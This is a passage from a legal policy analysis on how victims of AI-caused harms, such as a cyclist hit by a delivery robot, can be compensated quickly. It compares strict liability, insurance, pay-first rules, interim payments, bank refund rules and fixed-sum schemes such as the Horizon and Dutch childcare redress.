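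The New York University law professor Mark Geistfeld thinks such proposals ignore the insurance people already have. The usual case for strict liability, as Geistfeld (2026) describes it in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is that AI decisions are opaque, so victims will often be unable to prove carelessness or a defect, and that companies that pay for every injury have a reason to be careful. But a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers. Companies pass the cost of liability on through higher prices, so customers buy some of their cover twice. If the extra insurance costs more than the improvement in safety is worth, strict liability harms the people it was supposed to protect.

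Suppose, for illustration, that each year one in 1,000 owners of a household robot suffers an injury like the cyclist's, and that owners already pay an average of 20 a year in health premiums for the medical bills. If the manufacturer becomes liable for the whole 60,000, its insurer pays out an average of 60 a year per owner, so owners now fund 80 in payments for 60 in losses. If a third of each liability premium goes on lawyers and administration, owners pay 30 in liability premiums for the duplicated 20.

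Owners lose only part of that 30, because 20 goes to injured owners as double payment or back to their health insurers through subrogation. The waste is the other 10, plus whatever health insurers spend on recovery. On these figures, strict liability would make up for the duplication if it prevented about one accident in seven, before counting the cost of the precautions. If a higher share went to lawyers, that threshold would rise. A better recovery system would reduce how much people pay twice for the same cover.

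The argument is strongest for well-insured customers with mostly medical losses. Health insurance does not cover 40,000 of the cyclist's 60,000, so most of the operator's payment would not duplicate it. A defender of Geistfeld could reply that people choose not to insure against pain and suffering, and that strict liability forces them to buy this cover through higher prices. Hanson and Logue agree that the insurance value of such payments is unclear, but argue that the payments clearly improve deterrence, because a company that does not pay for pain has too little reason to prevent it.

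The argument also works less well for people without insurance. Hanson and Logue assumed that substantially all consumers had first-party cover, and cited a claim that the few without it were not central to the debate. But millions of Americans have no health insurance, and many more have no income protection. An uninsured person gets no duplicate payment from strict liability, because compensation from the company may be the only money available. Bystanders are another difficulty, because the robot's customers pay the higher price for cover that goes to the cyclist, who did not buy the robot and may never use a delivery service.

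AI companies may still be able to buy liability insurance. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about its availability to prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and that cyber insurance also started small before growing into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But this does not answer Geistfeld, because insurance can be easy to buy and still be a poor use of customers' money.

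### Does paying first let companies off?

The most serious objection to relying on victims' own insurance is that the company that caused the harm may never pay. Hanson and Logue called part of this problem the first-party insurance externality. Health insurers do not charge people more for using a dangerous product, so buyers have little financial reason to avoid it. If the manufacturer is not liable, neither it nor the buyer bears the full cost of accidents.

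*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, March 2026) applies this reasoning to AI and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Geistfeld's. For physical injuries, Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay regardless of fault, under a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation that would pay fixed benefits and replace lawsuits in state courts. He would not extend it to financial advice from AI, because a market crash can hit every customer at once and no company could insure against that. His argument is strongest for bystanders, who cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer robot.

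But liability does not always make companies safer. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that developers program safety measures with goals such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction under one influential definition. Strict liability would then penalise a developer for adding a safety measure that works most of the time. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence and warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks. Liability insurers also make the vast majority of injury payments, as Abraham and Sharkey show in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory*, so a careless company may bear the cost mainly through its premiums. Yao makes a similar point about AI agents and wants liability to depend on whether companies checked what their systems were allowed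 to do.

Subrogation is supposed to resolve the conflict between fast payment and deterrence. The cyclist's insurer pays now, the operator repays it later, and the operator still has the same reason to be careful. Early payment may even increase what the operator pays, because a cyclist who does not have to borrow for medical bills can afford to refuse a low offer. But subrogation weakens the health insurer's interest in safety. Rosenberg and Adediran argue that insurers could be good at spotting dangerous medical devices because they see so many patients' bills, but the prospect of getting money back gives them less reason to look.

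American health insurers recover very little compared with what they spend. Brien and Panis found that recoveries were between zero and 0.32% of claims at six large Ohio insurers in 2009, about 0.28% of premiums at eight Maryland health plans in 2011, and roughly 0.2% of benefits in audits of 13 plans for federal employees. They estimated that private health insurers recovered between $1.7 billion and $2.5 billion in total in 2010, against spending of $849 billion. A trade-press article in Employee Benefit News puts recoveries higher, at up to 1% of paid claims, and says that most health plans pursue recovery but often give it little attention.

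These percentages do not show that wrongdoers escape payment, because most health spending goes on illness, childbirth and other care for which nobody is to blame. If someone else were liable for 2% of all claims, insurers with a recovery rate of 0.25% would have got back one-eighth of what they could have claimed. If the true share were 0.5%, they would have got back half. Without knowing the true share, nobody can say how much deterrence is lost.

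Insurers that put more effort into recovery seem to recover more. The Phia Group's *The Real Cost of NSA Arbitration* says that many insurers and plan administrators recover $3 to $5 per member each year, compared with about $15 for specialist firms and $25 for Phia itself. Phia sells recovery services, so it has an interest in the comparison, and its clients may have different kinds of claims. Still, recovery is worth pursuing on a large scale. Optum's *Subrogation Services*, a sales document, puts the company's recoveries at nearly $1 billion a year.

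For AI harms, whether an insurer recovers what it paid will probably depend on whether the injury looks like an accident. The software that insurers use to find cases searches for diagnoses such as injuries and poisoning, so it would probably flag the cyclist's broken collarbone. It is less likely to flag a cancer that a diagnostic tool missed, or a psychiatric admission after months of conversations with a chatbot, because the bill looks like ordinary treatment. Even when an insurer spots the case, it would lose money by spending 30,000 on software experts to recover 20,000. Unlike a single cyclist, an insurer with 50 customers hurt by the same robot could spread that cost across 1 million in claims.

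## Can the law make one insurer pay before blame is settled?

The cyclist's health insurer would pay at most 20,000 of the 60,000 in losses. To get the rest paid early, a legislature can pass a pay-first rule, which names one company that must pay the whole sum while responsibility is still in dispute. That company can recover the money afterwards from whoever was responsible.

Britain has such a rule for self-driving vehicles, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. *The road ahead*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the aim is to spare injured people a long and costly claim against the manufacturer. The Act probably wouldn't help the cyclist, because it covers only motor vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely, and a pavement robot is unlikely to be one. But a legislature could copy the rule for robots, and its details show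 which disputes such a rule can postpone.

### How the British rule works

Under section 2, if a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, its insurer is liable for the damage. The injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer must also compensate the person in the driving seat, whom compulsory motor insurance normally doesn't cover. The rule covers death, injury and most property damage, but not damage to the vehicle itself. If a public body lawfully runs the vehicle without insurance, it pays as the owner.

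The insurer must also pay when the vehicle only partly caused the accident. If a careless van driver contributed to a crash, the self-driving car's insurer still owes the victim the full amount and can claim against the van driver later. Victims keep the right to sue the manufacturer or anyone else, but they no longer need to sue to be compensated.

Section 3 reduces the payment if the victim was careless, as in an ordinary negligence claim. Courts normally set the reduction by comparing two people's fault. A car cannot be legally at fault, so the Act treats the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. A person who causes the whole accident by switching on self-driving when it is not appropriate gets nothing.

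Section 4 lets a policy exclude payment to an insured person for injuries that result directly from a prohibited software change that the person made or knew about. The policy can also exclude payment if the person failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. But if the change or missed update injures a pedestrian, the insurer must pay the pedestrian and can then reclaim the money from the policyholder, as far as the policy allows.

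A lot depends on which updates count as critical. DAC Beachcroft's *Call for Evidence*, a 2026 submission to the government from an insurance law firm, asks for regulations that specify these updates, who must install them and by when.

Section 5 lets the insurer recover what it paid. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or a binding agreement has fixed the amount it owes the victim, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer instead. Under the Act's schedule, the insurer has two years from the date the amount was fixed to bring a claim. The victim has three years from the accident to claim against the insurer or, for injuries, three years from learning the key facts, if that was later.

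The insurer cannot profit from recovering money from the manufacturer. If a pedestrian accepts 48,000 from the insurer, which then recovers 55,000 from the manufacturer, the insurer must give the extra 7,000 to the pedestrian. The insurer and the victim together also can't collect more from the manufacturer than it owed the victim. The minister John Hayes explained both safeguards to MPs in 2017 (Parallel Parliament, *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate*). They are more generous to victims than the American rule that let James McCutchen's health plan claim most of his settlement.

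### What the claimant still has to prove

Under the Act, a claimant doesn't have to wait for payment while the manufacturer, the software supplier and the owner argue about who should reimburse the insurer, which can take years. The claimant still has to prove that the vehicle was driving itself and that it caused the accident, and the insurer can deny either.

A vehicle is "driving itself" only in a mode where no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. That excludes driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, so the Act would not cover a crash in Britain like the one in Key Largo. The victims would have to claim under ordinary motor insurance by showing that the driver was careless. The Act probably does not cover test vehicles either, as long as somebody in the driving seat has to watch the road. Insurance Times (2026) reports that Waymo, the American robotaxi company,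 began autonomous driving in London in April 2026 with a person in the driving seat.

In a car that either a human or the software can drive, the result depends on who was driving and who was hurt.

| Injured person | If the car was driving itself | If the human was driving |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist | The car's insurer pays if the car caused the accident | The car's insurer pays if the driver was at fault |
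| Person in the driving seat | The car's insurer pays if the car caused the accident, with some exceptions | No injury payment from a standard policy if the driver was at fault |

A pedestrian usually claims against the same insurer whichever Act governs the claim, but has to prove different things under each. For the person in the driving seat, which Act applies can decide whether the insurer pays anything. Weightmans' *Data sharing principles for AVs*, a paper setting out insurers' requirements, warns that without collision data an insurer will not know which Act governs a claim.

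The hardest cases will probably be crashes just after the car has asked its driver to take over. DAC Beachcroft cites a 2014 study that found people's steering could remain erratic for up to 40 seconds after they resumed control. If a car hits someone 15 seconds after the handover, the log will show that a human was driving. The injured person could argue that the accident began with a late or badly timed handover, while the car was still driving itself, but the Act's wording does not settle the point.

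The word "caused" is also open to dispute. Hogan Lovells writes that a claimant must prove only that the automated vehicle was "at fault", but section 2 does not mention fault. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van and a self-driving car hits her, although no car could have stopped in time. If causing an accident means physically bringing it about, the insurer pays, perhaps with a reduction for the child's own carelessness. If it means driving worse than a careful driver would have, she gets nothing from the car's insurer, and her lawyers need experts to assess how the software drove. The first reading fits the Act's wording better and is much quicker to apply.

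The Act also sets no deadline for payment. It makes the insurer liable, but an insurer that denies the vehicle caused the accident can still make the victim go to court.

### Who gets the vehicle's data?

The car's records could settle many of these disputes within days, but the claimant does not have them and the insurer may not either. In December 2025 the UK government asked for evidence on this, among other questions, in the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. According to the document, draft international rules would require self-driving systems to record certain events with a timestamp, probably including the start and end of self-driving, any human braking or steering, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. A collision would also make the system store more detailed data, such as sensor readings.

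Recording the data does not give insurers access to it. The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart had recommended a legal duty to disclose data that insurers need to decide claims fairly. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 did not impose that duty, but it lets ministers require data sharing through the rules for authorising vehicles and licensing operators. The Department for Transport accepted the recommendation and said it would consider making sharing compulsory. Without compulsory sharing, insurers would have to rely on agreements with the companies that hold the data and with their own customers.

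Insurers want the law to require companies to share their data. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, told Insurance Times that handling these claims under the present arrangements is "not going to work". He said that by the time an insurer has found the right company and asked for the data, the company may have deleted it, and that claims handlers won't be able to read the data if each operator uses its own format. DAC Beachcroft reports that the Association of British Insurers, the industry's trade body, also wants compulsory sharing in a standard format.

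Manufacturers have generally supported sharing data to determine liability, according to the Department for Transport, but insist that the amount be proportionate to that purpose. They may become less willing when an insurer wants the data in order to claim money from them. Polly Sayers of the law firm HCR Law told Insurance Times that some might refuse by citing trade secrets. Insurers also weaken their case for getting data when they ask for more than they need. The Department reports that some want data for setting prices, which has nothing to do with paying a particular victim. In *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* (November 2026), Allchorne advised insurers to avoid requests beyond core data sets where possible. He works for DAC Beachcroft, so this advice comes from the insurers' side.

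An insurer needs little data to start paying. A few lines of text could show whether the system was on when the car detected a collision, and they would reveal little about how the software works. To prove that the manufacturer should reimburse it, the insurer needs much more, including sensor data and probably details of the software. A rule that required only the short record within days, and left the rest to the insurer's later claim against the manufacturer, would give victims most of what they need without exposing many trade secrets.

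How long companies keep the data also matters. The draft international guidelines set no period. The Law Commissions proposed 39 months, which covers the three years a victim has to claim plus three months to retrieve the data, and the government is considering this. That period suits the victim's claim better than the insurer's later claim against the manufacturer. Suppose an accident happens in January 2028 and the victim claims in December 2030, just inside the limit. The company could delete the data in April 2031. If the victim's claim settles in mid-2032, the insurer has until mid-2034 to sue the manufacturer, but the records may have been deleted three years earlier. A careful insurer would request all the data as soon as the victim claimed, but would have only about four months to get it. Insurance Times reports that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers has asked for a stronger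 rule requiring companies to retain data relevant to compensation cases and protect it from being wiped.

### An untested rule

Section 2 has been in force since 21 April 2021, but it has had very little to apply to. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that fully autonomous passenger services were running in several American and Chinese cities but none had launched in Europe. Several companies were testing vehicles in London and hoped to carry passengers before the end of the year.

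The detailed British rules are also unfinished. The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026, and in June the Welsh Government still listed the responses as under review. Clyde & Co's *Automated vehicles* (2025) predicted that insurers' access to data could be among the most controversial points, and expected a consultation on draft regulations in the second half of 2026. The government published the draft safety principles for authorising vehicles only on 17 June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*. The industry body ITS UK was responding to them in September. The government is targeting the second half of 2027 for the remaining legislation, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

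There is therefore no useful record of how quickly insurers pay under section 2, or how often they deny that a vehicle was driving itself. Payment after a serious crash may be slow even with good data. DAC Beachcroft says police investigations into serious or fatal collisions typically take 18 to 24 months, and expects investigations of self-driving vehicles could take longer. An insurer does not have to wait for the police to finish before it pays, but it has a reason to wait if it doubts that the vehicle caused the accident.

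### The cyclist's claim under a pay-first rule

Suppose a legislature extends a rule like section 2 to delivery robots. The operator must insure the robot, and its insurer accepts that the robot was driving itself and knocked the cyclist down. The insurer pays the cyclist 60,000. It then spends 9,000 on lawyers and software experts to pursue the supplier, which still blames the map update. Because the evidence is uncertain, the insurer expects to recover at most 36,000, with a 70% chance of getting it.

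The insurer's expected net cost is the payment plus the cost of recovery, minus the average amount it gets back:

60,000 + 9,000 − (0.7 × 36,000) = 43,800

The accident costs the insurer 33,000 if recovery succeeds and 69,000 if it fails. The cyclist keeps 60,000 in both cases, so the risk of losing the argument about the software has moved from the cyclist to the insurer, which can spread it over many policies. If the recovery takes two years and the insurer could have earned 5% a year on the money, its expected cost rises to about 46,100.

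Pursuing the supplier would cost the insurer 9,000 and could recover 36,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 25%. If the supplier refuses to hand over its logs and the chance falls to 20%, the insurer would expect to recover only 7,200, so it would give up and bear the whole 60,000. The cyclist would not lose anything, but a supplier that may have caused the accident would pay nothing.

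Small claims have the same problem even with good evidence. If the insurer can expect to get back 42% of what it pays, as in the example, and recovery always costs 9,000, claims below about 21,400 are not worth pursuing one at a time. The insurer would pass these losses on to robot operators through their premiums. Operators could then demand better terms from their suppliers or switch to safer robots, so suppliers would still face some pressure.

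The insurer also has a financial reason to resist the pay-first rule. Under ordinary law, the cyclist, who had no savings, might have accepted 34,000. Under the pay-first rule, the insurer expects to lose 43,800, so it has a reason to argue that the rule does not apply, for instance because the cyclist had already skidded on the wet tram rail. If it can prolong that argument for two years, the cyclist will again have to borrow and settle cheaply. The insurer has less room to do this when simpler facts trigger payment.

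### Pay-first rules elsewhere

Other countries have chosen different triggers, and some of their rules apply only when insurers disagree about which of them is responsible. Every European Union member state has a body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers. If that body and an insurer disagree about which of them must pay, perhaps because the policy may have lapsed before the crash, Article 11 of the EU's Motor Insurance Directive requires national law to designate one of them to compensate the victim without delay. If it turns out that the other should have paid, it reimburses the one that did.

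Ontario has a broader rule for accident benefits, which people injured in car crashes receive regardless of who was at fault. The first insurer to receive a completed application must pay the benefits while it and other insurers dispute which of them is responsible. It generally has 90 days to notify the others, and arbitrators decide any dispute the insurers can't resolve. But the benefits are limited, and a seriously injured person still has to sue for the rest.

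Under Oregon's workers' compensation law, the state regulator can order one insurer to pay an injured worker while several insurers dispute which of them is responsible, and adjust the money between them afterwards. Such disputes can arise when a worker has had several employers, or when one employer has had several insurers. For example, a worker's back may have worn out over three jobs, and each insurer may blame the other two. The regulator can order one to pay first only if they all accept that the worker is otherwise entitled to compensation. If one insurer denies that work caused the injury at all, the regulator cannot name a first payer.

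Under India's "pay and recover" doctrine, a court can order an insurer to pay the victim first and then recover the money from the vehicle's owner. Indian courts developed the doctrine for cases where the insurer says its customer broke the terms of the policy, often by letting someone drive without a valid licence. The Supreme Court's 2004 judgment in National Insurance v. Swaran Singh is a leading example. Section 4 of the British Act similarly makes the insurer pay outsiders despite the policyholder's breach. But an Indian insurer pays after a tribunal has made an award, so the doctrine does not shorten the wait for that award.

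Germany, Japan and Shenzhen have adapted general rules on road accidents to automated vehicles. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries arising from its operation, without proof of fault, unless the cause was an overwhelming outside event. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. The rule is the same whether a person or a computer was driving, so a pedestrian does not have to prove that the automated system was on. German law caps this liability and sets a higher cap for automated driving. It also requires cars with automated driving functions to record the time and position when control changes hands, and gives claimants a right to the data they need.

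Japan's 1955 law on motor injuries makes whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit liable for injuries to others. To avoid liability, the operator must prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. A pedestrian hit by a faulty self-driving car therefore does not have to prove the defect. In 2018, a government study group decided to keep this system while automated and ordinary vehicles share the roads, and to look for ways to help insurers recover money from manufacturers.

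Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, an early Chinese law on automated vehicles, the driver pays first if the vehicle's side is responsible for an accident. If the car has no driver, the owner or manager pays. If a defect caused the accident, whoever paid can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller. The victim does not have to sue a software company, but somebody still has to decide first that the vehicle's side was responsible.

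| Rule | First payer | Needed before payment | Argument that can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 2018 Act | The vehicle's insurer | The vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident | Who was at fault |
| EU Article 11 | An insurer or a public body, as national law decides | The victim is entitled to compensation | Which of the two should pay |
| Ontario | First insurer to receive the form | A completed application for benefits | Which insurer should pay |
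| Oregon | The insurer or employer that the regulator names | Everyone accepts that the claim is otherwise valid | Which employer or insurer is responsible |
| India | The vehicle's insurer | An award by a tribunal | Whether the customer broke the policy terms |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | Operation of the vehicle caused the injury | Whether the software was defective |
| Japan | The operator, through compulsory insurance | Operation of the vehicle caused the injury, and the operator cannot prove the defences | Whether the manufacturer should reimburse the insurer |
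| Shenzhen | The driver, owner or manager | The vehicle's side was responsible | Whether a defect caused the accident |

All these rules rely on compulsory insurance, so there is usually money to pay the victim. The victim can easily find the payer through a number plate or an employer's name, without knowing who wrote the software. Most of the conditions that trigger payment are facts that a claims handler can check from a form, a policy or an accident report.

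The British trigger is harder to check than the German one, because it depends on what the software was doing at a particular moment. Britain could drop that condition for pedestrians and cyclists and make the vehicle's insurer liable whoever was driving. Insurers would then also pay for accidents in which a human drove carefully and nothing was wrong with the car. They could not recover that money from anyone else, so all motorists would pay for it through their premiums.

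## Can money be paid while the investigation continues?

Where no pay-first rule applies, as is probably true for a pavement robot in Britain, the cyclist can still sue and ask the court for an interim payment. This is money the defendant pays before the court decides the claim, and it counts towards the final award.

In England, Part 25 of the Civil Procedure Rules governs these payments. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* (2025) replaced that part from 6 April 2025, and the conditions are now in rule 25.23. A judge can order a payment if the defendant has admitted liability, if the claimant has already won and only the amount is undecided, or if the judge is satisfied that the claimant would win a substantial sum from that defendant at trial.

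The cyclist may not meet any of these conditions, because the operator and the software supplier blame each other. Under rule 25.23(f), the judge can still order any of the defendants to pay if satisfied that the claimant would win a substantial sum from at least one of them, even without knowing which. Every defendant must also be a public body or have insurance for the claim. If another defendant turns out to be responsible, the court can make it reimburse the one that paid.

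### Would the cyclist qualify?

This condition works well when the companies dispute only how to divide responsibility among themselves. But if the operator argues that the cyclist had already skidded on the wet tram rail, the judge must first be satisfied that this argument would fail at trial. The condition is not met if all the companies may have taken reasonable care, as in the Law Commission's example of the household robot.

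The insurance requirement can also be hard to meet. If the map company is a small foreign firm without insurance, suing it means that not every defendant is insured. The cyclist could leave the company out of the lawsuit, but then the judge has to be satisfied that either the operator or the software supplier would lose, even though both blame the map.

Even when a defendant has an insurance policy, it may be unclear whether the policy will cover the claim. Exchange Chambers' *Buttar Construction Limited v Arshdeep [2021] EWCA Civ 1408* describes a case in which joists collapsed and two defendants blamed each other. The claimant needed rehabilitation and couldn't pay for it. The first judge thought it more likely than not that one of the two would lose at trial, but could not tell which. Both had insurance, but their insurers were reserving their positions and might later refuse cover. The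 judge treated both defendants as insured anyway, and the dispute went to the Court of Appeal. Doubts about a policy can therefore hold up an interim payment even when the case against the defendants is strong. This could happen often with AI, where an insurer can argue that another kind of policy should cover the loss.

The payment cannot exceed a reasonable proportion of what the claimant is likely to be awarded after a deduction for their own carelessness. If the judge expects the cyclist to win 48,000 after the reduction for riding without lights, a payment of half would be 24,000. This would cover the early bills, so the cyclist would not have to borrow and could refuse a low offer.

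The cyclist can't apply until the defendant's deadline for acknowledging the claim has passed, usually two weeks after the defendant receives the details. The cyclist must then give at least 14 days' notice of the hearing. The application needs evidence of what the claim is worth, including any medical reports. In theory, the cyclist could therefore be paid within two or three months of suing, but needs a lawyer willing to start the case.

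Insurers can also pay voluntarily. Unless the defendant agrees, nobody may tell the trial judge about an interim payment until the judge has decided liability and damages. An insurer can therefore pay for physiotherapy, for example, without appearing to admit fault.

### The French test

French judges can order a similar payment, called a *référé-provision*, in a summary procedure separate from the main case. Article 835 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets the judge make an award when the defendant's obligation is "not seriously contestable", according to the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The order is provisional and does not bind the court that later decides the case, as Dalloz Actualité's *Assignation en référé devant le juge des contentieux de la protection* explains.

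A dispute about causation does not always prevent an interim payment. Servier, a French drug company, sold Mediator until the authorities suspended it in November 2009 because it could damage the heart. A woman who had taken it for ten years had diseased heart valves. Servier blamed her existing heart condition, her other risk factors and two older drugs. A court-appointed expert considered these explanations, ruled out the older drugs and attributed 80% of the harm to Mediator. Servier had offered her 5,000 euros, but the appeal court ordered it to pay 50,000 euros on account, and the Cour de cassation (2016) upheld the order.

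The claimant first applied to the public compensation office for medical accidents in September 2011, and the appeal court made its order in November 2014. The judge could dismiss Servier's objections only because an expert had already answered them, so the claimant still had to wait for most of the investigation. An earlier order had at least given her 10,000 euros towards the cost of the case, which matters to a claimant who has to pay for experts.

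Another Mediator patient lost a 10,000-euro payment of this kind. Servier argued that scientists could not have discovered the defect when it sold her the drug, a defence under product liability law. The appeal court rejected this because Servier had not clearly proved it. The Cour de cassation (2015) overturned the payment, holding that the judge should have asked only whether the defence was serious. Servier had not relied on that defence in the 50,000-euro case. An AI developer probably would, and could plausibly argue that nobody knew how to find the fault in a new kind of system.

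A French judge applies the test to each defendant's obligation separately. If the operator and the supplier each have a serious argument that the other is responsible, the cyclist might get nothing from either, whereas an English judge could order a payment under rule 25.23(f). But a French judge can order an uninsured company to pay. French courts have made provisional awards to breast implant patients. In England, a review proposed interim sums for people injured by pelvic mesh.

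### How banks pay before they finish investigating

Banks return disputed money much faster than courts do. In the United States, Regulation E gives a bank 10 business days to investigate when a customer reports an error in an electronic transfer, such as an unauthorised payment. Under *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), a bank that needs longer can usually take up to 45 days, or up to 90 for some transactions, including debit card purchases in shops. But it must first credit the customer's account with the disputed amount and any interest due, and let the customer spend the money. The bank can hold back up to $50 if it has reason to believe the transfer was unauthorised.

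If the bank finds no error, it can take back the credit. It must explain its decision, provide the documents it relied on if the customer asks, and notify the customer when it withdraws the credit. For five business days after that notice, it must also honour cheques and standing payments that the credit would have covered, without charging for the overdraft.

Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found banks giving provisional credit late or not at all, and sometimes leaving out the interest. Bochicchio, in *CFPB Field Hearing*, calls provisional credit "the critical issue" in this process. A customer may have spent the money or closed the account before the bank finds that there was no error.

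Regulation E does not usually help people who were tricked into sending the money themselves, because banks treat such a payment as authorised, even if a scammer cloned a daughter's voice to get it. In Britain, this is known as authorised push payment fraud. Since October 2024, payment firms there have had to refund most victims, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The equal split is crude, because one bank may have ignored obvious warnings while the other did nothing wrong, but the firms don't have to argue about which was more careless, and the victim's refund doesn't depend on the answer.

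Reimbursement is limited to £85,000 per claim. FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed* reports that firms may deduct up to £100, except from vulnerable customers, and that the regulator expected most victims to have their money within five business days. Firms can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, and the rule covers only transfers between UK accounts, according to Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025).

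The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the rule's first 18 months, to 31 March 2026, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. The closed claims include rejections, so these percentages don't show exactly how quickly victims were paid. Of about 438,300 claims, 301,500 qualified. The rest, nearly a third, fell outside the rule, for example because the bank considered the matter an ordinary dispute with a seller.

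Some banks feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The regulator reports no sign of this, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. The 3% figure is weak evidence, because it also depends on how strictly firms apply the exception. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation found the policies brought net benefits in their first year. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, objects that the evaluation under-reports romance and investment scams, which victims may not recognise for months or years.

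An AI-assisted scam qualifies on the same terms as any other, because the rule depends on how the victim paid. A parent who sends £4,000 to a scammer with a cloned voice can claim if the money went to another UK account by Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers. The rule doesn't cover payments sent abroad, and it excludes many cryptocurrency scams. The regulator's figures don't separate scams that used AI, so they don't show how many of these victims got their money back.

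This kind of claim is easy to value because bank records show exactly how much left the account and when. Nobody can value the cyclist's pain or future earnings that precisely within five days, but an insurer could pay a hospital bill almost as quickly.

### Fixed sums after the Dutch and Horizon scandals

When a system harms thousands of people, a government can avoid valuing each claim by offering everyone the same amount. The Netherlands and Britain did this after scandals involving automated systems, though neither system was modern AI. The Dutch tax authority used a fairly simple risk-scoring model alongside its officials' own decisions, and the British Post Office used conventional accounting software called Horizon.

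The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and demanded the money back, ruining many of them. In December 2020 the government promised each victim a flat 30,000 euros, whatever they had lost. Parents who had lost more could keep the 30,000 and ask for a fuller assessment. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims after an initial check. The full assessments were much slower. Officials missed their legal deadlines so often that courts ordered the authority to pay penalties to waiting parents, and the government repeatedly postponed the date for finishing the assessments.

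Fujitsu's Horizon software wrongly showed money missing from post office branches. Postmasters had to make up the supposed losses, and courts convicted hundreds of them. In May 2020, the Post Office opened a compensation scheme for people without convictions, expecting a few hundred claims. It had received 2,417 by late November but had paid nobody by December, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Has financial redress been delivered promptly?*.

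Since September 2024, these postmasters have been able to take £75,000 instead of having their losses assessed (Post Office, 2026). By 31 July 2026, the Post Office had paid about £704 million in fixed sums to more than 9,300 claimants, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). A separate scheme offers £600,000 to people with quashed convictions, and the inquiry found that virtually everyone who accepted in its first year had been paid. The inquiry concluded that without fixed offers, the government and the Post Office would still be "many years away" from compensating everyone.

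| Scheme | Who can claim | Fixed sum | Full claims settled by 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Most postmasters with false shortfalls but no conviction | £75,000 | 12,260 of 14,609 |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | Members of the group that sued the Post Office, if they had no conviction | £75,000 | 457 of 486 |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | Postmasters with quashed convictions | £600,000 | 505 of 535 |

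People who wanted a full assessment often waited far longer. In January 2025, 314 of the claims the Post Office had received before the end of November 2020 were still unresolved. By then the two sides were mostly arguing about how much each person had lost, not whether Horizon was to blame. The inquiry thought the backlog existed mainly because no independent person was responsible for pushing them to settle. An appeals process now exists, but by July 2026 it had settled only 26 of 120 complete claims.

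For most claimants, £75,000 was generous. The Post Office's offers to the original 2,417 claimants averaged about £47,500, and at least two-thirds of them later received top-ups to £75,000. Some of the first offers may have been too low, since the inquiry doubted that many claimants had received full and fair sums. But a postmaster who lost £200,000 has to choose between £75,000 soon and perhaps the full amount years later. Someone in debt may take the smaller sum, for the same reason the cyclist might accept 34,000. The Dutch design avoids this choice because its flat sum is a minimum.

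The Post Office can now pay a claimant who disputes an assessed offer up to 100% of it as an interim payment while the dispute continues, according to its *Horizon Shortfall Scheme* (2026). By June 2026 it had made 505 interim payments to the original claimants, worth £39 million. A newer scheme for Capture, another Post Office program, also makes preliminary and interim payments, according to *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

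By October 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid more than £1.7 billion and settled 87% of claims (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*, 2026). The Post Office hoped to finish most of the fully assessed claims by the end of the year (Post Office, *Over 12,400 eligible Horizon Shortfall Scheme claims received before scheme closure*, 2026). Claimants have not had to wait for Fujitsu's share, and a parliamentary committee was still urging the company to make an interim payment in 2026 (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, 2026).

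### What mistaken payments cost

Anyone who pays before an investigation ends will sometimes pay people whose claims later fail. Suppose robots injure 1,000 people and each receives an interim payment of 15,000. If 400 of the claims fail, the payers have given 6 million to people who were not owed it. If they recover 1.2 million, a fifth of it, they lose 4.8 million plus the cost of collection. The 4.8 million works out to 8,000 for each of the 600 valid claims.

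Early payments also save claimants money. In the earlier example, the cyclist paid about 8,400 in interest on money borrowed to cover the early bills. If all 600 people with valid claims would otherwise have borrowed on those terms, they save about 5.1 million in total, slightly more than the 4.8 million loss. If only half would have borrowed, they save about 2.5 million, and the case for paying early depends on benefits that are harder to value in money, such as earlier treatment and not having to accept a low offer. Even if everyone with a valid claim would have borrowed, the savings would no longer cover the loss once about 41% of claims failed.

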